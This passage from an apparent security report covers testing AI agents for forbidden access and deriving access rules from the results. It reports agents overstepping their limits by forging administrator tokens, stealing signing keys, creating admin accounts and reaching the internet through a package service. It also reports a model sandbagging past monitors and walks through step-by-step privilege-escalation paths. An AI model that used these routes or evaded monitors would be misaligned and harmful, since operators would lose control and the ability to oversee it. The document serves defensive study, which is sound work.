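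Even when both tests use matching starting positions, the success rate of an agent told to attack may not apply to one that attacks unprompted. The instructed agent can use its whole budget on the attack. An invoice agent that starts looking for a way into the payroll server on its own may give up sooner, or it may work more quietly to avoid detection. Multiplying the rate of unprompted attempts by the instructed agent's success rate gives an approximation, which testers can improve by recording how far the agent gets in each unprompted attempt.

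### What the numbers can support

Suppose a company runs its invoice agent 1,000 times a day. Each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to cross a boundary, and 60 per cent of attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is

1,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.6 = 0.06 a day

or about one every 17 days. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show how a risk that looks negligible in a single run can become a regular event.

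The calculation gives the right average only if the rates stay the same when agents work together. It also doesn't show whether successes happen one at a time or all at once. Two variations illustrate the difference.

In the first, agents attempt to cross the boundary on only one day in 1,000, when a faulty update affects 100 of that day's runs. The average attempt rate is still 1 in 10,000. In the second, attempts begin as rarely as in the original example, but 50 other agents can see each one through a shared folder, and 90 per cent of them join in. Wijk and colleagues found about the same share in the Hugging Face attack.

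| | Average successes a day | Chance of at least one success in 30 days | Typical number of successes when it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.06 | 83% | 1 |
| Shared trigger | 0.06 | 3% | 60 |
| Agents that join in | 2.76 | 95% | 28 |

If the agents share a trigger, the company would probably have no breaches for a year or two and then about 60 in a day. When agents join one another, even the average is off by a factor of 46, because the testers measured the 1 in 10,000 rate on agents that couldn't see each other. Agents can also succeed or fail together. If all 100 affected agents depend on the same flaw, there could be a 60 per cent chance that they all succeed and a 40 per cent chance that none do.

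The incidents contain several such clusters. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents attacked the same company. Most of the 19 actions AISI catalogued came from one agent's sustained activity. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled from the Hugging Face attack had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Testers should therefore report how many separate scenarios and groups produced their results, as well as the number of runs.

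Small samples create a further problem. Suppose the 60 per cent success rate comes from 6 successes in 10 attempts. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for a measured rate *r* in *n* attempts runs between

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *r* = 0.6 and *n* = 10, the interval is about 31 to 83 per cent. The company's expected successes could then be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.08 a day, even if it knew the attempt rate exactly.

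The company won't know the attempt rate exactly, and this uncertainty is much larger. If an agent makes no attempt in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the rate at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attempts. After 100 runs without an attempt, the true rate could be near 3 per cent, or 30 attempts a day at this company. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an attempt.

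Those runs would also have to be independent. If testers use 300 scenarios and run each 100 times, but the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they have only 300 independent observations and can rule out only rates above about 1 per cent.

A more practical approach is to look for conditions that make attempts common and then estimate how often those conditions arise at work:

P(attempt) = sum over conditions of P(condition) × P(attempt | condition)

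If an invoice task breaks partway through in 1 run in 1,000, and the agent tries something forbidden in 10 per cent of broken tasks, then broken tasks alone lead to forbidden attempts in 1 run in 10,000. A few hundred test runs that start with a broken task could give a usable estimate of the 10 per cent, and the company could use its job records to estimate how often tasks break. This method misses any condition that nobody thought to test. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how often the conditions in its own simulations, such as impossible tasks and unclear authorization, occur in deployment.

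### Does assumed breach grant too much?

One objection is that these tests exaggerate risk because testers give the agent advantages it might never obtain. The incidents provide some support for this, since AISI says its own design choices partly enabled what its agents did. A test that supplies a stolen password or control of a shared service would also produce alarming results at many well-run organizations.

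The objection doesn't apply to the first position, which contains only what the organization has already given the agent, but it does apply to the other two if a report presents their results as the overall chance of harm. A report can avoid this mistake by stating each result with its condition, such as "40 per cent, given the technician's password".

It is also hard to know in advance how much starting access is too much. On 25 June, a proposal to start a test of OpenAI's research network with administrator access to the package service might have seemed far-fetched because the agents had only a shared login for installing software, but agents obtained administrator access the next day.

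The complaint is more convincing when it concerns safeguards and defenders. A test without filters or monitoring can overstate the risk from a product that has both, as OpenAI's comparison of its research and production set-ups suggests. Testers can run the test twice from the same starting position, once with the protections in daily use and once without them. The first run gives an estimate of the present risk, and comparing the two shows how much the organization's safety depends on those protections.

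### Can any test reveal a misaligned insider?

A more serious objection is that no test before deployment can reveal an agent with harmful aims, because such an agent would behave well until it had real access. Tests can miss serious problems even without deliberate deception. For example, Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without them. The one trained without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably made the model less aligned.

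OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Better tests could still catch some failures. Anthropic says it had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5's rate of severely harmful actions was more than twice that of any of the seven other Claude models tested. Earlier tests, which lacked these starting conditions, had missed this difference. However, Anthropic designed the exercise after the incidents, so its success doesn't show that testers could have anticipated the problem. A model that was deliberately hiding its aims might also have passed.

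The paired design doesn't rely entirely on catching a model that pretends to be harmless. Even if the pretence defeats the propensity test, a capability test can still show what someone could reach from the agent's account. The agent may hold back in the capability test too. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI found Astra could deliberately underperform when prompted to, in ways that escaped even monitors designed to detect it. Testers therefore shouldn't use only the model they plan to deploy. They can also have models from several developers and a human professional attack from the same account. If any of them reaches the payroll server, the deployed agent may be able to reach it too, however well it behaved in its own tests.

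## From test results to access rules

When a test agent reaches something it shouldn't, the organization has to decide which permission to change. The agent's path usually relies on several permissions, and removing one may be enough to block it. Because the testers know exactly what the agent started with, they can record each step of the path, change a permission and start the agent again from the same position.

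### Finding the permission behind each step

Suppose a company runs many coding agents that share one login to a package service, which supplies them with software. In a capability test, an agent starts with that login and takes control of the cluster where the company runs its programs. From the logs, the testers record this path:

agent account → package service → administrator role → store of secrets → cluster

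Each arrow means that anyone with access to the item on its left can get access to the item on its right. The testers then ask which permission each step relied on and whether anyone needs that permission for legitimate work.

| Step | Permission it relied on | Needed for work? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account to package service | Right to download software | Yes | Keep it, but give each agent its own login |
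| Service to administrator role | Right to renew the shared login, which a flaw turns into administrator rights | No | Issue logins that agents can't renew, and fix the flaw |
| Administrator role to secrets | The service's right to read the whole store | Only one secret | Give the service that secret and cut its connection to the store |
| Secrets to cluster | A permanent administrator key in the store | Rarely | Issue a key for an hour at a time, after a person approves it |

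The second step resembles a real one. OpenAI reports that its agents used their shared login to get a genuine renewal token and submitted it with a forged administrator token. The package service should have rejected the forgery but returned a valid administrator token. The agents needed both this flaw and permission to renew tokens, so removing either would have blocked this route.

Before any change, the agent's account leads to all four assets. The company first gives each agent its own login, which works only for downloading software. The agent can then reach only one asset, the package service. Next, the company separates the service from the secrets. This doesn't change how many assets the agent's account can reach, but it matters if an agent becomes the service's administrator in some other way, such as through an undiscovered flaw.

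| Design | Assets reached from the agent's account | Assets reached if the agent becomes administrator another way |
|---|---|---|
| Shared login | 4 | 4 |
| Narrow login for each agent | 1 | 4 |
| Narrow logins, and secrets separated from the service | 1 | 2 |

If the company made only the second change, the agent would reach two assets whether or not it compromised the package service. The narrow login is therefore the better single change unless the service is compromised, in which case the separation is better. OpenAI's agents became administrators of the package service by three different routes in less than a month, so a company in its position shouldn't have relied on the service staying secure.

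The count treats all assets as equal, although losing the cluster would probably be much worse than losing the package service. A company can also estimate how likely an agent is to reach its most valuable asset. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of finding another route to the administrator role, and the rest of the path always works, narrow logins alone leave a 20 per cent chance of losing the cluster. Separating the secrets reduces the chance of losing it along this path to zero.

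A real network has too many arrows to draw by hand, but software can list who has which permission and work out what each account can reach. It can include only the connections that someone has entered or that it can read from the settings. An agent test can reveal connections the software missed, as AISI's test did when it found a path that the platform's engineers hadn't seen.

### Testing the change

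The quickest way to check a change to the access rules is to repeat the recorded steps exactly and confirm that they now fail. The testers should also let the agent search freely from the same account, because it may find a way around the change. They should then run the agents' ordinary jobs to check that they still work.

None of these checks covers the separation between the service and the secrets, because the agent now gets stuck before it becomes an administrator and never tries to read the store. To test that separation, the testers have to start another run in which the agent already has administrator access to the service.

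The number of free searches needed depends on how often the agent succeeded before the change. If the change made no difference, an agent that used to succeed in 6 of 10 runs would have less than a 5 per cent chance of failing four times in a row. An agent that used to succeed in 1 of 10 would have to fail 29 times in a row for the chance to be that low. Paths that agents rarely find therefore take the most runs to retest.

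OpenAI's July rebuild shows that a few early failed attempts to get out can be misleading. On 6 July, about twelve hours after the rebuilt package service came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet by a different route.

### What each measure is for

The changes in the example belong to a small set of measures that security teams already use for people and ordinary software.

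| Measure | Threat it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | A stolen login that exposes every agent's access, and logs that don't show which agent acted | The agent's own login may carry too many rights |
| Short-lived credentials | Keys that leak or that earlier agents leave behind | An attacker may be able to issue new ones |
| Least privilege | A hijacked, careless or hostile agent that goes beyond its task | The task itself may require dangerous permissions |
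| Network segmentation | Lateral movement from a compromised machine or service | A shared service may connect the segments |
| Approval for rights increases | An agent that widens its own access | The approver may not look closely, or may be another agent |
| Independent layers | An unknown flaw in one control | The layers may depend on the same credential or service |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register, and staff should regularly compare the register with the agents running. A similar register of administrator accounts might have exposed the ones that OpenAI's agents created for themselves.

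The same agencies want credentials to expire when a job ends. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest lifetime that still works. It also suggests that a separate program add the credential to each request, so that the agent never holds it and can't pass it on. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained year-long access tokens from the package service. Shorter lifetimes would have made those tokens useful for less time, but they would not have limited the damage on 19 July, when agents found the signing key and made themselves new administrator credentials.

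Expiry is also less useful if a system checks permissions only once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer support agent that gets broad access when it starts up. An attacker later compromises its scheduling tool, and the agent keeps using the old approval to manage customers' accounts. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request.

For network segmentation, the NCSC advises blocking all connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones. OpenAI's controls blocked some connections. On 9 July, they stopped an agent that had gained full control of its virtual machine from reaching the internet directly, but the agent then went through the package service, which was allowed to connect. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organizations to separate the machines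 that run agents from supporting infrastructure and from the services that run the models.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would have the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. They would also forbid agents to change their own privileges. If one agent delegates rights to another without approval, the grant should have an expiry time and a record of who granted which rights to whom.

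### When two layers fail together

Suppose an agent has to get past two controls, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

If the controls are independent, the second is no more likely to fail when the first has failed, and the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If both accept the same administrator credential and fail only when an agent steals it, they always fail together. The chance that both fail is then 0.1 × 1, or 10 per cent, so the second control adds no protection.

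Most real pairs probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an agent steals a credential that defeats both controls, and the rest of each control's failures are independent. Each control must then fail about 5.3 per cent of the time when nobody has stolen the credential, so that its total is still 10 per cent:

P(both fail) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

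A third control of the same kind would reduce this only to about 5.0 per cent, because the stolen credential would defeat it too. A third control that didn't accept the credential and failed independently of the others would reduce it to about 0.5 per cent. An organization with several controls should therefore look for weaknesses they share before adding another.

Even independent layers get weaker if an agent can keep trying, so at least one layer has to detect failed attempts and stop the agent.

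### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's plan for its research network is the main documented example of a company turning this kind of finding into new controls. Its August report lists most of the plan under "Changes made", but the wording shows that much of it was unfinished. The table separates the finished changes from the unfinished ones, as of 26 August 2026.

| Area | Described as in place | Under way or planned |
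|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Technical controls that keep high-risk workloads off the internet, except through a cached service for specific needs | Limiting outside connections across all research clusters to approved destinations |
| Sandboxes | Virtual machines for all high-risk code, with separate network controls on the sandbox and the cluster | Isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach |
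| Monitoring | Automated review of agents' reasoning and actions in frontier training, evaluations and internal coding | Covering every workload that has tools, adding sensors to machines and setting decoys that raise an alarm |
| Stopping a test | On-call staff who can end an experiment at any hour | A company-wide tool for halting tests by type, and automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert |
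| Security testing | Existing red-team exercises | OpenAI's own models attacking the defences regularly and, eventually, continuously |

Several of these measures correspond to steps the agents took. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers, and may have exposed part of the research network to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The two layers of network control for high-risk code are meant to be independent, since one belongs to the sandbox and the other to the cluster around it.

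The plan is much more specific about networks than about identities. OpenAI removed the shared login in July and lists least privilege and strong authentication among the fundamentals, but its plan doesn't include a separate identity for each agent. Network controls may matter more than identity controls for short-lived research containers. A company whose agents work in email and finance systems would need identity controls more, because its agents have legitimate connections to those systems.

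OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI designed the monitoring with the incident in mind. Staff also have to act on an alert, and in June they received one and let the test continue. Under the new rules, they should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This would prevent the same mistake if staff follow the rules.

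The August report gives no results from a test of the new design. The most useful test would put agents back in the July position, with the same tasks and budgets but no real route to outsiders.

### Official guidance in 2026

Government advice on agents' access has developed quickly this year, but much of it is provisional. In February, NIST published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists largely of questions. These include how to identify an agent, how to issue and cancel its keys, and how to link its actions to the person who authorized them. Another is what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources into something more sensitive than any of its parts, a case that access rules for individual files would miss.

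The draft proposes adapting existing standards. One candidate is OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with a limited token instead of the user's password. Another is SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. The work would eventually produce a practical guide with a working example built from commercial software. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference talk, reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has also published two posts on agent identity: *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

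In more definite guidance published in May, CISA, the NCSC and four other agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Many companies already use them for more than that. In its interim advice of 20 August, aimed mainly at organizations that give agents a lot of autonomy, the NCSC asks these organizations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. It ranks network restrictions in four levels, from unrestricted access to a locally run model with no outside connection. The NCSC says formal guidance will replace this advice.

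New Zealand's cyber security agency addresses a narrower case, using AI to search for software vulnerabilities. Its *Frontier AI* (NCSC-NZ, 2026) recommends running the AI in a sandbox, under a service account with only the permissions it needs, and ideally only in a test environment. AISI's exercise on its staging copy used much the same setup, except that AISI deliberately gave the agent a researcher's rights.

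By autumn, US agencies were also preparing for access controls to fail. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. In December, CISA issued guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents faster, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

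### What a closed path leaves open

Closing one path doesn't show that no other exists. Two teams that search separately can get a rough idea of how many remain. If one team finds five paths, the other finds four, and two paths appear on both lists, a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations puts the total at

5 × 4 / 2 = 10

The teams have found seven different paths, so about three remain. Teams that use similar models will tend to find the same paths, which makes this estimate too low.

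A test result can go out of date even if the network stays the same, because a new model may find paths that earlier ones missed. Networks also change, and OpenAI points out that security gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. In the procurement example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the organization reviewed the agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents gradually came to trust whatever it did.

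Organizations can recalculate which assets each account can reach whenever somebody changes a permission, because this takes little effort. A full test with an agent takes more effort but can find unknown flaws, so it makes sense to run one on a regular schedule and before introducing each new model. Outside assessors could do some of this work, and Charnock and colleagues want them to keep checking whether earlier fixes are still effective.

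Access rules also can't prevent harm that an agent can do with the permissions its job requires. An email agent has to read and send messages, so a company can't remove the permissions it would need for blackmail. Narrower permissions would prevent the harm in an example from the agencies' May guidance, in which an agent that installs security updates can write almost anywhere on a company's machines. An insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them. Installing patches doesn't require deleting logs, so the company could remove that permission.

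### The cost to useful work

The main argument against narrow access is that it makes agents less useful. Companies use agents partly because nobody has to plan every step in advance, but least privilege requires someone to know which permissions those steps will need. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but they don't answer the question in their draft. OpenAI says that its controls before the incident balanced security against usefulness, because some research tasks needed software packages or web pages.

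Approvals also take time. If agents request more access in 2 per cent of a company's 1,000 daily runs and each request takes three minutes to review, reviewers spend an hour a day on approvals. At 20 per cent, they spend ten hours and may start approving requests without reading them, in which case the approvals would no longer be an effective control.

Tighter access can also lead agents to attempt more forbidden actions, because it makes more tasks impossible to finish. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive but didn't give it internet access. The agent tried and failed to make the package service fetch the files. Suppose narrower permissions raise the share of runs with a forbidden attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 but cut the success rate of those attempts from 60 to 5 per cent. At 1,000 runs a day, expected successes fall from 0.06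 to 0.025 a day. This is a 2.4-fold reduction, compared with 12-fold if the attempt rate had stayed the same.

These drawbacks vary widely between permissions. In the package service example, separating the service from the secrets doesn't affect the agents' work, because none of them needed those secrets. Giving each agent its own login takes some engineering time but doesn't block any task. A company can start with changes like these and use its logs to find other permissions its agents never use.

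Permissions that an agent needs only occasionally are harder to decide. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest starting with little access and adding more as the agent proves reliable, and they prioritize containing risk over efficiency. The NCSC suggests running agents only during office hours at first, when people can watch them. An agent should also be able to ask for a missing permission and stop without penalty if nobody grants it. For an invoice agent, such requests should be rare enough for a person to read each one. A research agent with unpredictable tasks will need to make more requests, and it may be easier to give it broad access inside an isolated network that contains nothing valuable.
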